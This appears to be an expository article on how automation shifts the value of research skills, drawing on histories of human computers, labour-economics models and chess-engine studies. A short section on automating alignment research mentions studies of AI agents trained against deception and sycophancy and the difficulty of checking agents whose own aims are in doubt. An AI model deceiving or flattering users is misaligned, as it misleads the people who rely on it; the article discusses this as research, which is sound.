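# Which human research skills gained value after tools automated part of a scientific field

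## What it means for a research skill to gain or lose value

Scientific research requires many skills, such as calculation, laboratory work and judging which questions deserve effort. When a tool automates one part of the work, the skill people used for that part tends to lose value. Other skills may gain value because the quality and speed of the work now depend more on them. Economists and historians have studied such shifts in several fields, and AI systems that can do research have made them a practical concern for working scientists.

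Human computers, people who did calculations for a living, are an early example. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) describes the women who did this work at Langley, an American aeronautical laboratory that later became part of NASA. They read wind-tunnel pressures off photographic film, did the calculations with slide rules and desk calculators, and plotted the results. A 1942 laboratory document credited them with doing more in a morning than an engineer could do alone in a day. Electronic computers eventually made the profession obsolete (*Hidden Figures and Human Computers*, Smithsonian Magazine, 2018), but some of what the women knew remained valuable. When the laboratory's parent agency acquired an electronic computer in 1947, a group of human computers under Sara Bullock took charge of programming it. Christine Darden, who joined as a computer in 1967, moved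 into research on sonic booms and earned a doctorate in engineering.

### Substitutes, complements and bottlenecks

A tool substitutes for a skill when it does what the skill did, so people need the skill less. A skill complements a tool when the tool makes the skill more valuable. The same machine can substitute for one skill and raise the value of another. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) gives the example of a construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator. That worker can generally expect lower wages as excavators spread, while a colleague who can drive one is in a better position.

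Autor explains complements with the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which one failed step ruins the whole product. Suppose an experiment has five steps and each goes right half the time. Perfecting the fifth step raises the chance of a good result from about 3% to about 6%. If a tool has already made the other four steps reliable, the same improvement raises the chance from 50% to 100%, so the skill behind the fifth step makes a far larger difference.

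A bottleneck is the slowest remaining step, which limits how much the whole process produces. If a study takes eight days of calculation and two days of checking, a tool that makes the calculation instant lets a researcher finish five studies in the time one used to take. After that, only faster checking can raise output. The people who do the checking do not necessarily benefit. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Gans considers lawyers who have automated nine tenths of their job. The remaining tenth may expand to fill the day if cheaper and better service brings in more clients. Otherwise, there is less legal work and fewer lawyers are needed.

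### Three measures of a skill's value

Pay and employment are the measures economists use most, and they can move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two American occupations that lost many routine tasks to computers. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their average wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over: the less expert ones for accounting clerks and the more expert ones for stock clerks.

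Pay also reflects how employers classify the people who do the work. *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) describes the roughly 200 women who calculated artillery trajectories for the US Army during the Second World War. The army graded the job "subprofessional" even though it involved solving nonlinear differential equations. Langley did the same, and a junior computer there started at $1,440 a year, while men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers at $2,600. Payroll records can also miss changes in the work itself. Gans describes a software engineer who lets AI handle documentation and routine debugging and spends the time improving a tool instead, a large change in the job that may not have changed the salary.

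Another approach is to measure how well people's scores on a skill predict their results. Chess suits this method because every game has a clear outcome and players have an Elo rating, which estimates their strength from past results. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, collected the tournament games of 112 players. In ordinary chess, a player whose rating was about 183 points higher was roughly 22 percentage points more likely to win. The researchers could then run the same calculation on games the same people played with the help of chess engines, and see how much of the link remained.

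The method is hard to apply to science because few fields have outcomes as clear as a win or a loss. It also measures only differences between people, so a skill that all competitors have equally does not predict who wins, even if nobody could compete without it.

The remaining measure is how far a skill limits the output of the whole research process. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) applies this measure to a hypothetical future in which AI does nearly all computer-based science better and more cheaply than people. Ideas, code and analysis become plentiful, but four things stay scarce: the choice of worthwhile questions, access to the physical world, sound judgment of which claims the evidence supports, and institutions that can answer for decisions. A similar shift has begun in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a single AI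 model, and DeBardeleben observes that review, correction and computer-checkable proof are becoming the limiting work in the field.

This measure bears most directly on what a researcher should learn next, but it is the hardest to quantify. A bottleneck may also have little to do with skill. Accelerators, for example, have a fixed number of hours of beam time, which training cannot increase. A bottleneck may also be temporary. DeBardeleben concedes that with capable AI agents, selecting questions and validating claims should take less effort too, since both involve reasoning. A bottleneck is sure to last only where a task needs something that reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement that nobody has made.

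### The people who drop out of the data

All of these measures can mislead when the data cover only the people who stayed in a field. An example from outside science is AT&T, which replaced telephone operators with mechanical switching across more than half of its US network between 1920 and 1940, one city at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% after a city made the change. Later generations of young women found other jobs, for instance as typists, secretaries and food service workers, so their employment rate did not fall, and that rate alone would suggest little harm.

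Feigenbaum and Gross also followed individual operators from one census to the next, using family-tree records to trace women whose surnames had changed when they married. Ten years later, operators in the cities that had automated were less likely to be working than similar operators elsewhere. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

Research on scientists' careers usually tracks people through their publications, so those who leave are hard to follow. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examines how researchers fared after 2013, when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) began to transform their field. Those who stopped publishing at the venues under study are missing from the later data. Scientists one standard deviation more productive before 2013 had less than half the odds of leaving, so the remaining sample leans towards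 people who were already doing well. But among equally productive scientists, those who had persisted with their earlier research were no more likely to leave than those who had not. This makes it less likely that departures alone explain why persistence appears to carry a penalty.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports higher productivity and more citations for scientists who adopt AI. Its model of career changes treats anyone with no publications after 2022 as having left academia, so a chemist who moved to a company laboratory and stopped publishing is counted the same way as one who could not find a job. In the chess study, Krakowski and colleagues sampled people who had entered tournaments with engines, so the sample leaves out players who never took up engines or who gave up chess because of them.

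### Six classes of skill

Sorting research skills into six classes makes it easier to compare fields as different as chess and genomics. The human computers and the engineers who worked with them provide an example of each class.

- Execution is doing by hand the step that the tool now does. The army's computers worked out the flight of a shell point by point, and one trajectory could take them several days.
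- Tool operation is choosing, running, tuning and combining the tools. Six of the army's computers went on to program ENIAC, the electronic machine that took over the trajectory calculations.
- Specification is turning a loose question into an input or statement precise enough for the tool to work on. Kathleen McNulty, one of the army's computers, recalled that a shell wobbled badly as it slowed to the speed of sound, so the calculation might have to advance by hundredths of a second there instead of tenths. Anyone who gives the problem to a machine has to build that into the instructions.
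- Checking is finding out whether the tool's output is right and answers the question asked. According to the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer*, astronauts did not fully trust the early machines, and John Glenn relied on the Langley mathematician Katherine Johnson to check their calculations.
- Problem choice, often known as research taste, is deciding which questions are worth pursuing and when to drop one. At Langley this fell to the engineers, who took the finished plots and designed the next tests.
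- New evidence is the production of data that the tool cannot supply, usually by experiment. The wind tunnels gave Langley pressure readings that no calculation could have replaced.

The classes overlap. The women who programmed ENIAC, for example, both operated the machine and specified problems for it. People also often learn to check results and choose problems by doing routine work themselves. DeBardeleben points out that junior scientists acquire judgment from failed runs and imperfect data, and that institutions will have to find other ways to teach it if AI agents take over such work. A drop in the value of execution could therefore lead, some years later, to a shortage of people who can check results.

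Others have drawn up similar lists. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), on the use of AI to design and model psychology experiments, predicts that human effort will move towards defining problems, devising decisive tests and collecting rich data from people. These correspond roughly to specification, checking and new evidence. Three of DeBardeleben's four scarce resources match problem choice, checking and new evidence. The fourth, accountable authority, is not among the six classes because institutions grant it and people cannot acquire it by practice.

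In each field below, each class is rated "gained", "lost" or "no evidence". "No evidence" means that nobody has measured a change, not that the skill held its value.

### The fields and the evidence

The table shows which step the tool took over in each field, when, and what kind of evidence researchers have. The dates are approximate because tools spread gradually. Chess engines, for example, had passed the level of world champions more than two decades before emlyon's *Understanding transformative effects of AI on the international chess community* (2019) appeared, but players took years to work them into their preparation. A natural experiment, which studies a sudden outside change that affected some people or objects and not others, supports a claim about cause better than a history or a survey does.

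| Field | Step the tool took over | Approximate date | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Calculating variations (possible sequences of moves) and evaluating positions | Late 1990s | Game records |
| Motion sensing | Tracking a moving body in three dimensions | 2010 | Natural experiment |
| Structural biology | Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence | 2020–2021 | Natural experiment |
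| Statistics | Computing tests and fitting models | 1960s–1970s | Repeated analyses of the same data, error audits |
| Genomics | Assembling and comparing DNA sequences | 2000s | Costs, surveys, laboratory comparisons |
| Computational chemistry | Calculating the properties of molecules | 1970s onward | Histories, experimental checks |
| Mathematics | Verifying each step of a proof and, more recently, writing the proof | 1970s for verifying, 2020s for writing | Formalization projects (translating proofs into a form that a computer can check), mathematicians' accounts |
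| Alignment research | Proposing methods and running experiments | 2025–2026 | Experiments with AI agents, surveys, arguments |

### Why alignment researchers ask the question now

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Its researchers have a particular reason to care about automation, because AI is already speeding up AI development. According to figures DeBardeleben cites, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday by mid-August 2026. These figures are preliminary, and they measure activity rather than progress. Still, if work on making AI more capable accelerates and alignment research does not, developers will have stronger systems without better ways to align them.

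Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether AI models can help alignment researchers in the same way they already help developers of new models. A later Anthropic study had AI agents devise training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three cases from the organization Arcadia Impact. It accepts that alignment research may need automation to keep pace, but adds that people then need tools to inspect what the agents did and determine whether the results are useful.

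Researchers have to decide what to learn before it is clear which steps AI agents will take over. Fields that were automated earlier are an imperfect guide. ENIAC took over only arithmetic, but AI agents can already write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, so they may substitute for several classes of skill at once. Checking their work also poses a special difficulty in alignment research, because the agents are the same general kind of AI system as the ones whose aims are in doubt.

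## Economic theory on automating part of a job

Most jobs consist of many tasks, and a tool usually automates only some of them. The effect on workers depends on which tasks remain. Autor and Thompson, who compared the accounting and stock clerks, modeled this effect and tested the model on American occupations.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson start from three assumptions. First, expertise runs along a single scale, so a worker can do every task up to a certain level of difficulty and none above it. Second, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and each worker has to do all those that machines cannot, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. Third, once a machine does a task, nobody needs the expertise for it. Tasks stay bundled because splitting them up takes time and effort. For example, professional workers file their own travel claims because only the traveller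 knows the reason for each expense.

Suppose task difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6. The job also includes generic tasks, which need a person but no special skill. When machines can handle everything up to 0.3, workers spread their hours over fewer tasks, produce more and, if the machines are productive enough, earn more. Their wage rises again as machines reach 0.4 and then 0.5. Once machines reach 0.6, they can do every task that required expertise. Anyone can then do the remaining work, so newcomers enter and the wage drops at once to the level of other jobs that require no expertise. A skill can therefore gain value while machines take over easier tasks, then lose its whole wage premium once they can do the tasks that require it.

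This formal version assumes that machines take over the simplest tasks first, but real tools can start with tasks of any difficulty. Autor and Thompson therefore test a looser prediction. If a tool removes an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining tasks are harder on average, so fewer people qualify and wages rise. If it removes the expert tasks, more people qualify and wages fall. Accounting clerks fit the first pattern and stock clerks the second.

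The same tool can have both effects within one profession. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the example of AI that writes code. Routine code is a minor chore for senior software engineers, who can spend the time they save on design. For junior engineers it is the most expert part of their work, so their pay is likely to fall, although more people may enter the field. The effect can also change over time. Amazon's inventory systems first automated the mental part of warehouse work, and its robots are now beginning to automate the physical part, which could leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs.

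### The test on American occupations

Autor and Thompson compared government descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018 with changes in wages and employment between 1980 and 2018. They scored expertise by the words in the descriptions, ignoring what the words mean. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary reading material and appears mainly in one subject, because specialists coin words for things they often discuss and outsiders rarely come across them. "Elasticity" qualifies because it nearly always appears in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it doesn't qualify because it appears in law, medicine and journalism. A task's score is the average score of its words, and an occupation's score is the average score of its tasks.

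The two sets of descriptions almost never use the same wording for the same task, so an OpenAI model turned each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two tasks counted as the same if their numbers were close enough. The comparison showed which tasks had disappeared and which were new. File clerks, for instance, stopped operating a keypunch and began entering data into computer systems.

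A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise score went with wages about 18% higher. That is a large difference in expertise, since proofreaders and electricians are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. But a rise of just 0.1 standard deviations went with 5% to 7% lower employment over a decade, relative to other occupations. Separately, a 10% increase in the number of tasks in an occupation went with 3.3% higher wages and 14% more workers. On their own, changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the variation in wage growth between occupations and 2% of the variation in employment growth.

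These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson added a stricter test based on routine tasks, which follow explicit rules and suit computers. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks in 1977 and two thirds of those that had disappeared by 2018. Using only the 1977 descriptions, they calculated how each occupation's expertise score would change if it lost all its routine tasks. Relative to other occupations, wages fell where the calculation predicted a loss of expertise and rose where it predicted a gain.

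The employment result was weaker and appeared only when the researchers excluded four occupations that had shrunk drastically, including telephone operators. Machines had taken over nearly all the work in those occupations, whereas the model covers jobs in which some work always remains for people. The model therefore offers little guidance on a field that tools might take over completely.

### Limits for research jobs

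The expertise score underrates scientific work that ordinary words can describe, such as Autor and Thompson's example of a physicist who devises procedures for the physical testing of materials. It also underrates decision-making, because official descriptions of managers' work use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Among managers, a higher score goes with slightly lower pay. Choosing a research question would probably get a similarly low score.

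The study also treats each occupation as one data point, so it cannot show whether value shifted from one skill to another among people with the same job title. Autor and Thompson could not tell with confidence whether wages rose because the same people earned more or because less qualified workers left.

Some of the assumptions also fit research badly. Scientists work in teams, and someone who cannot check a statistical model can collaborate with someone who can, so being unable to do the hardest task does not always exclude a person. Research skills also cannot be ranked on a single scale, since an excellent experimenter may be unable to do what an average theorist does every day. The 18% figure is therefore weak evidence about scientists' pay. The distinction between losing the hard part of a job and losing the easy part is still useful, because it gives a reason to expect opposite results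 in different fields.

### How the bottleneck moves

Expertise determines who can do the work that remains after automation. How much a skill adds to output also depends on how many hours the work takes. A project might need 60 hours of analysis, 25 hours of checking and 15 hours of choosing the question. If a tool cuts the analysis to 1 hour, the project takes 41 hours instead of 100, and a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year can finish about 49 projects instead of 20.

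Suppose the researcher learns to check in 10% less time, which saves 2.5 hours per project. Before the tool, this would have cut the time per project from 100 hours to 97.5 and raised output by 2.6%. With the tool, it cuts the time from 41 hours to 38.5 and raises output by 6.5%. A 10% cut in analysis time used to raise output by 6.4% and now raises it by 0.2%. The table also shows what happens if a second tool then cuts checking to 1 hour.

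| Step | Hours at first | Gain from 10% less time | Hours with analysis automated | Gain from 10% less time | Hours with checking automated too | Gain from 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 60 | 6.4% | 1 | 0.2% | 1 | 0.6% |
| Checking | 25 | 2.6% | 25 | 6.5% | 1 | 0.6% |
| Choosing the question | 15 | 1.5% | 15 | 3.8% | 15 | 9.7% |
| Total | 100 | | 41 | | 17 | |

After the second tool, choosing the question takes 15 of the 17 hours, so getting faster at it saves far more time than improving any other step. Someone who had spent years learning to check faster would have lost most of the benefit. How long a skill keeps its new value depends on how soon a tool automates that step too.

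The arithmetic also limits how much any one tool can raise output. Even if the analysis took no time, 40 hours would remain, so output could rise to at most 2.5 times its old level. The economist Chad Jones has applied similar reasoning to the whole economy, calculating that automating all cognitive labour, about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50% (reported in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026, *AI in Science*).

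Agrawal and colleagues' own model of research instead multiplies the productivity of four stages: generating a question, generating an idea, designing a candidate solution and testing it. A 10% improvement at any stage therefore raises output by 10%, however good the other stages are. The two approaches suit different effects of a tool. Hours add up, so a tool that saves time makes the slower steps matter more in percentage terms. Chances of success multiply, as in the five-step experiment described earlier, so when a tool makes one step more reliable, improving another step has the same percentage effect as before, but on a larger total.

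The example assumes that a tool doesn't change the hours spent on checking, but it may. If its output is full of subtle errors, checking will take longer. Checking time could grow from 25 hours to 84 before the tool stopped saving any time. Checking would then be an even larger part of the work, and a person who did it well would be even more valuable.

### Why a bottleneck skill may be poorly paid

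In the example, checking limits output once the tool does the analysis, but checkers do not necessarily earn more. If many people can do the checking, a laboratory that needs more of it can hire them at the going wage. Stock clerks' pay fell after scanners took over the calculations, because almost anyone could do the remaining work of counting and shelving goods.

Althoff and Reichardt find a similar effect in their model of AI and wages. They estimate that AI raises average wages by 24% and substantially reduces inequality. They attribute the whole reduction in inequality to AI making work simpler, which lets people with different levels of skill compete for the same jobs. A skill that everyone needs can therefore give the people who have it little advantage.

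Pay may also stay low if demand for the product does not grow. Suppose a laboratory has money for only 20 projects a year, and the tool reduces its work from 2,000 hours to 820, of which checking still takes 500. The need for checking has not grown, and researchers who used to do the analysis may now compete to do it. If cheaper research brings in money for 30 projects, checking grows to 750 hours, but total work is only 1,230 hours. The laboratory would then need more checking but employ fewer people than before the tool. It would need about 49 projects to bring total work back to 2,000 hours.

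Autor and Thompson assume that demand responds so strongly to lower costs that an occupation's share of total output grows when it becomes more productive. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because employers needed no more accounting. In science, demand probably varies by field. There may be no shortage of questions, but budgets and other researchers' attention are limited. Because demand also affects wages, they are an unreliable sign of which skill holds a field back.

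### Where new checkers come from

So far, the example has taken skills as given. In practice, juniors acquire many of them by doing the work that tools take over first. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, model an economy in which people start as workers, who carry out tasks, and later become managers, who create new ones. A worker's skill grows at the rate

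φ = δ(f − τ*)

where f is the total range of tasks, τ* is the range that machines do, and δ is how much people learn from the tasks left to them. If there are 100 tasks and machines do 20, workers learn from 80. If machines do 50, learning slows by more than a third, unless managers have created 30 new tasks in the meantime.

A cheaper tool therefore encourages firms to automate existing tasks but also helps managers create new ones. Managers who learned more as workers are better at this, so they create more tasks for the next generation to learn from. If one generation learns little, the next has even less to learn from.

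Afrouzi and colleagues find that when people can learn a lot on the job, the same price of technology can support either a high-learning or a low-learning economy. Cheaper technology speeds up learning in the high-learning economy and slows it in the low-learning one. At a low enough price, machines can do all the workers' tasks and learning can stop, which they call a human-capital trap.

Firms do not prevent this because each is too small to affect the skills of the whole industry, and a worker can take those skills to a competitor. A worker cannot solve the problem by accepting lower pay, since how much people learn depends on the tasks that firms leave to all workers. Profits are nearly the same in the two economies, so the loss falls almost entirely on workers. Afrouzi and colleagues propose a tax on the profits from automated tasks and a subsidy, at the same rate, for creating new ones.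 They warn against taxing the technology itself, which would also make new tasks more expensive.

In the example, a researcher with 20 projects a year spends 1,200 hours on analysis and 500 on checking. With the tool and 49 projects, analysis takes about 49 hours and checking about 1,220. If people learn to check by doing analysis, the field needs more than twice as much checking while losing 96% of the practice that teaches it. The shortage of skilled checkers would not show at first, because researchers who trained before the tool would still be at work, but it would grow as they left. In simulations by Afrouzi and colleagues, faster workforce turnover widens the gap between the two economies and makes the low-learning one possible at higher technology prices. A field that many people leave after a few years may therefore be at greater risk.

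This remains a theory. Afrouzi and colleagues chose the values in their simulations to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. To support their main assumption, they cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people randomly assigned to use AI acquired fewer skills. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) also assume that workers learn by doing junior tasks, and examine how automating those tasks affects long-run output.

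The most doubtful step in applying the model to science is the assumption that learning depends only on how many tasks people do. If checking is good practice for checking, the tool leaves the most instructive work in place, and juniors could start on it earlier. People can also learn from tools, as chess players do when they train against computers. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) finds that AI assistants can partly make up for lost experience but can also weaken juniors' incentive to learn by doing the work themselves.

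Science also trains people differently from most firms. A doctoral student often works closely with one supervisor and accepts low pay in return for training. According to Afrouzi and colleagues, Garicano and Rayo model such apprenticeships and find that they can survive AI if the benefits to both sides exceed the cost of taking on a novice. In Ide's model, by contrast, novices sometimes cannot afford to pay for their training through lower wages, which leads to too much automation. Autor and Thompson expect new forms of training, similar to medical residencies and flight simulators, to replace entry-level work that disappears. Whether a field runs short of checkers may therefore depend as much on how it trains people as on what its tools can do.

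### Predictions for the fields

The models lead to predictions that evidence from the fields can support or contradict:

- **Execution should matter less and the slowest remaining step more.** Records that link individual skills to results, such as those from chess, are the most direct test.
- **The number of people in a field should depend on which step the tool takes.** If it takes a step that kept others out, newcomers should enter and established specialists should lose part of their advantage. If it takes the easy steps, a smaller group should do more demanding work.
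- **Total output should rise by less than the speed of the automated step.** AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, should shorten drug discovery only as far as finding those shapes was holding it up. Money and staff time should move towards the steps that remain.
- **A skill's gain should end when a tool takes over that skill too.** Teams of a chess player and an engine could beat either alone for only a brief period, according to Autor and Thompson. Fields with a longer history of automation can show whether other gains lasted longer.
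- **A shortage of checkers should appear late, if at all.** Errors should become more common, or stay common, after a tool has let people skip the work that used to teach them to spot mistakes. If people can learn to check without doing the calculations themselves, there should be no such delayed effect.

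## Evidence from game records on chess engines and opening preparation

Chess engines, programs that calculate and evaluate moves, play far better than any person. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) compares the estimated rating of Stockfish, the strongest engine, with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, the highest any human has reached. Stockfish is rated 3,642 and Carlsen peaked at 2,882, a gap about as wide as that between a decent amateur and the world champion. Tournament rules ban engines during ordinary games, but players use them heavily to prepare. A few tournaments have allowed engines during play, so researchers can compare how valuable the same skills are with and without an engine.

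### How players prepare an opening

In the opening, the first phase of a chess game, both players often follow moves they studied at home. In the 1990s grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess) still prepared mainly with a wooden board, a notebook and model games, according to Pacheco's *The Modern Approach to Opening Study*. Databases changed preparation before engines did. In January 1987 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, had two days to prepare for eight opponents from a Hamburg team. He recalled that a computer found 192 of their games in about ten minutes, a search that could have taken his trainers days (quoted in Prost, *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, 2012). He won six games and drew two.

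With a modern engine, preparation for one opponent goes roughly like this:

1. The player looks up the opponent's past games and picks an opening that the opponent is likely to allow.
2. The engine evaluates the positions that can arise. It gives a number in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the best sequence of moves it has found for both sides. A value of +30 means that White's advantage is worth about a third of a pawn.
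3. The player looks for a novelty, a move that does not appear in any recorded game, and uses the engine to test it against the strongest replies.
4. The player decides between the highest-rated move and a slightly weaker one that the opponent is less likely to have studied.
5. The player memorizes the chosen line, along with the answers to the most likely deviations.
6. At the board, the player repeats the line from memory. Once the opponent leaves it, the player has to work out the next moves unaided.

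Engines now do most of the calculation in the second and third steps. The other steps still depend on the player, and a mistake in any of them can lose the game.

### The flawed preparation of 2004

Vladimir Kramnik defended his world chess title against Peter Leko in Brissago, Switzerland, in 2004. In the eighth game Kramnik played White and entered the Marshall Attack, a favourite opening of Leko's in which Black gives up a pawn to attack the white king. Kramnik played quickly, while Leko spent 50 minutes on his 16th move, according to The New York Sun's *Homework*. By the 18th move they had reached a position without precedent, and Kramnik was still playing quickly.

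On move 24 Kramnik gave up his queen for a rook. After his next move he had a pawn two squares from becoming a new queen, which was enough compensation according to his preparation. Leko then moved his own queen deep into Kramnik's position, and Kramnik was lost. If Kramnik had pushed the pawn, it would have become a queen on move 30, with check, but Leko could have checkmated him three moves later. Kramnik moved his king instead and lost in 32 moves. Prost writes that he lost "without having played a single move of his own". He still kept his title by winning the last game, which tied the match at 7–7.

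Accounts differ on why the engine did not reveal the flaw. The New York Sun's columnist wrote that computer analysis showed White winning and that the position was too complicated for a computer. But in an email exchange included in ChessBase's *Game 8* (2004), the commentator Mig Greengard reports that Fritz, an engine ChessBase sells, found the problem in 20 seconds. The line in which White gets a new queen misled it for a few minutes at most.

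Both accounts could be right, because an engine's answer depends on the position it starts from. Mathias Feist, one of Fritz's programmers, guessed in the same exchange that Kramnik's team had stopped analysing a move or two too early. The next moves were forced, so the team may have seen no reason to play them out, and an engine that started further back would have needed a very long time to find the flaw. The team also had dozens of lines to check. Alternatively, Feist guessed, the team had found the flaw but Kramnik forgot the correct 23rd move. According to the New York Sun's analysis, a queen move at that point would have led to a draw.

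If the first explanation is right, the failure was in checking. A few minutes of computer time on the final position would have been enough, but somebody had to pick that position out of dozens. If the second is right, the failure was in memory. Feist thought that Kramnik might have seen the danger himself if he had been thinking during the game instead of relying on his preparation. One game cannot show how often such failures happen. Engines have since become much stronger and their evaluations far more reliable, but that does not mean a person can use those evaluations.

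### Which evaluations a person can use

An engine's evaluation assumes perfect play from then on. A position at +50 may be easy for White, or it may hold that value only if White finds eight difficult moves in a row. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models this difference. The probability that a player finds the best move is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

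where Δ is the gap in centipawns between the best move and the second best, and Δ₀ describes how small a gap the player can notice. Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. Multiplying the probabilities for each move gives the chance of following the whole line. He looks eight half-moves ahead (four by each side) and treats a line as too demanding if that chance is below 1 in 16, which corresponds to an entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of more than 4 bits.

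If the best move is 30 centipawns better than the next at each of eight steps, an expert has a 95% chance of finding each one and a 68% chance of finding all eight. A beginner's chances are 57% and about 1%. If the gap is only 5 centipawns, even the expert has about a 2% chance of finding all eight.

Barthelemy applied the model to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For beginners and intermediate players, demanding lines were common even when one side was several pawns ahead, but for experts they were concentrated in the roughly 64% of positions where neither side led by more than a pawn. Openings between strong players usually stay within that range, so preparation often deals with the positions whose evaluations are hardest to use.

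These results come from a model, and Barthelemy did not test whether real players found the moves. The model also counts the second-best move as a failure even when it is almost as good, so it probably exaggerates the difficulty of balanced positions. But players describe the same problem. During the 2024 world championship, a commentator quoted by Anicker spoke of a "terrible" disconnect between computer preparation and a player's own understanding. Players often go wrong soon after an opponent leaves the line they memorized, because they never knew why its moves were good. Prost, who trains children, found that very young pupils would prefer one move to another because the computer gave it +0.26 instead of +0.17.

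### The value of surprise

Professionals all have access to the same engines, so strong analysis no longer gives anyone an edge by itself. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) note in *Mixture of Masters* that many professionals fear chess will become uniform as everyone studies the same recommended moves. But unexpected moves become more valuable as players become more predictable. A move that an engine rates 20 centipawns below its top choice may still be a good one if it makes 15 moves of the opponent's preparation useless.

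According to Anicker, some grandmasters with exceptional memories have responded by trying to prepare more deeply than their opponents, while others deliberately choose a weaker move early on so that both players have to think for themselves. Predictable players are vulnerable to preparation, as when one French grandmaster faced a computer-prepared sacrifice 18 moves into his favourite opening. Peter Svidler, a six-time Russian champion, said half seriously that the future belonged to an unusual first move, pushing the pawn in front of the king's knight one square, because it avoids preparation altogether.

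Pacheco, a FIDE Master (two ranks below grandmaster), recommends openings whose typical positions the player understands well, because the player can then keep playing sensibly after a surprise without knowing every line. He thinks that the engine's first choice is not always practical, and that players gain an edge by being able to select from a vast number of possible lines.

The best evidence that surprise affects elite play is indirect. Bilalić and colleagues found that elite players' moves had become slightly less precise in recent years and could not explain why. Anicker thinks the likely cause is that players deliberately leave well-analysed lines, but he did not test this. His evidence comes from 271 hours of commentary on 11 major tournaments between 2013 and 2024, along with interviews, forums and videos. It can show how players and commentators talk about engines, but not how many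 games a good surprise wins.

### Games played with engines

To measure how much skills are worth when engines are allowed, Krakowski and colleagues found their 112 players, from 39 national federations, in the records of all the official tournaments that had allowed engines by 2017. They then added the same people's ordinary tournament games from 2000 to 2017. Their main analysis covers three formats:

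- 4,929 conventional games, in which people played without engines.
- 905 centaur games, in which each side was a person who could consult an engine at any time.
- 122 engine games, in which engines chose the moves and people only selected, tuned and managed them.

In conventional games, a rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of winning by 22 percentage points, as noted above, and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur games, a higher rating had almost no effect beyond a tiny reduction in losses, and in engine games it had no detectable effect. Engine strength did not predict results either. Good engines were free or cheap, and when a private engine introduced a better method, open-source engines soon copied it.

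Games with engines were also more alike. Draws made up 39% of conventional games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. Serious mistakes were about a sixth as frequent in centaur games as in conventional games, and unusually good moves were less than half as frequent.

Players' skill at working with engines still mattered. The researchers estimated this skill from each player's earlier results in the same format. A player one standard deviation more skilled was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win in centaur games and 8.4 points less likely to lose in engine games. This skill was unrelated to ordinary chess strength in centaur games and may have been negatively related to it in engine games.

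The winners of centaur and engine tournaments also had unusual backgrounds for chess players. Krakowski and colleagues found information on 12 of the 20 winners. Ten of those 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering and worked in one of those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, averaging 1,994, just short of the American federation's threshold for an "expert".

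It is less clear what this skill consists of. Players can choose an engine, adjust its settings to exploit a rival's weaknesses and build its database of openings. But despite an extensive search, the researchers could not find a single explanation of how people add value in engine tournaments, perhaps because competitors keep their settings secret. Past results, the measure of skill, could also reflect a faster computer or more time to prepare. As a check, the researchers instead counted how many different engines a player had used, and a higher count predicted fewer losses in centaur games. This supports the idea that the skill is real, but does not show what it is.

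Several other limits affect the results:

- The average rating was slightly above 1,800, the level of a good amateur, so the study says little about what a world-class player could add to an engine. Stronger players did take part in the early years, with an average of 2,462 in 2005, and the findings held for the centaur games of 2005 to 2008.
- With only 122 engine games, the results for that format are fragile. Adding the engine's strength to the analysis left 74 games, too few to detect the effect of skill with engines.
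- Draws were so common in games with engines that any difference between players had less room to show.
- Centaur play is not opening preparation. A centaur can ask the engine for help on every move, while a player who has prepared with one must remember its answers and then manage alone.

The last point explains why chess strength could lose nearly all its value in one format and keep it in the other. The ban on engines in ordinary games protects the value of players' own calculation. Without the ban, players would lose much of the advantage they had built up over years.

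### How the centaur advantage faded

Kasparov began to promote centaur chess soon after he lost to the IBM computer Deep Blue in 1997. Engines of that period calculated far better than people but were weak at planning and at evaluating quiet positions. A strong player could make up for those weaknesses. In a 2005 tournament, teams of people and computers beat the strongest engines. Two American amateurs who were skilled at directing their computers to examine positions deeply won the tournament, ahead of grandmasters who also used engines.

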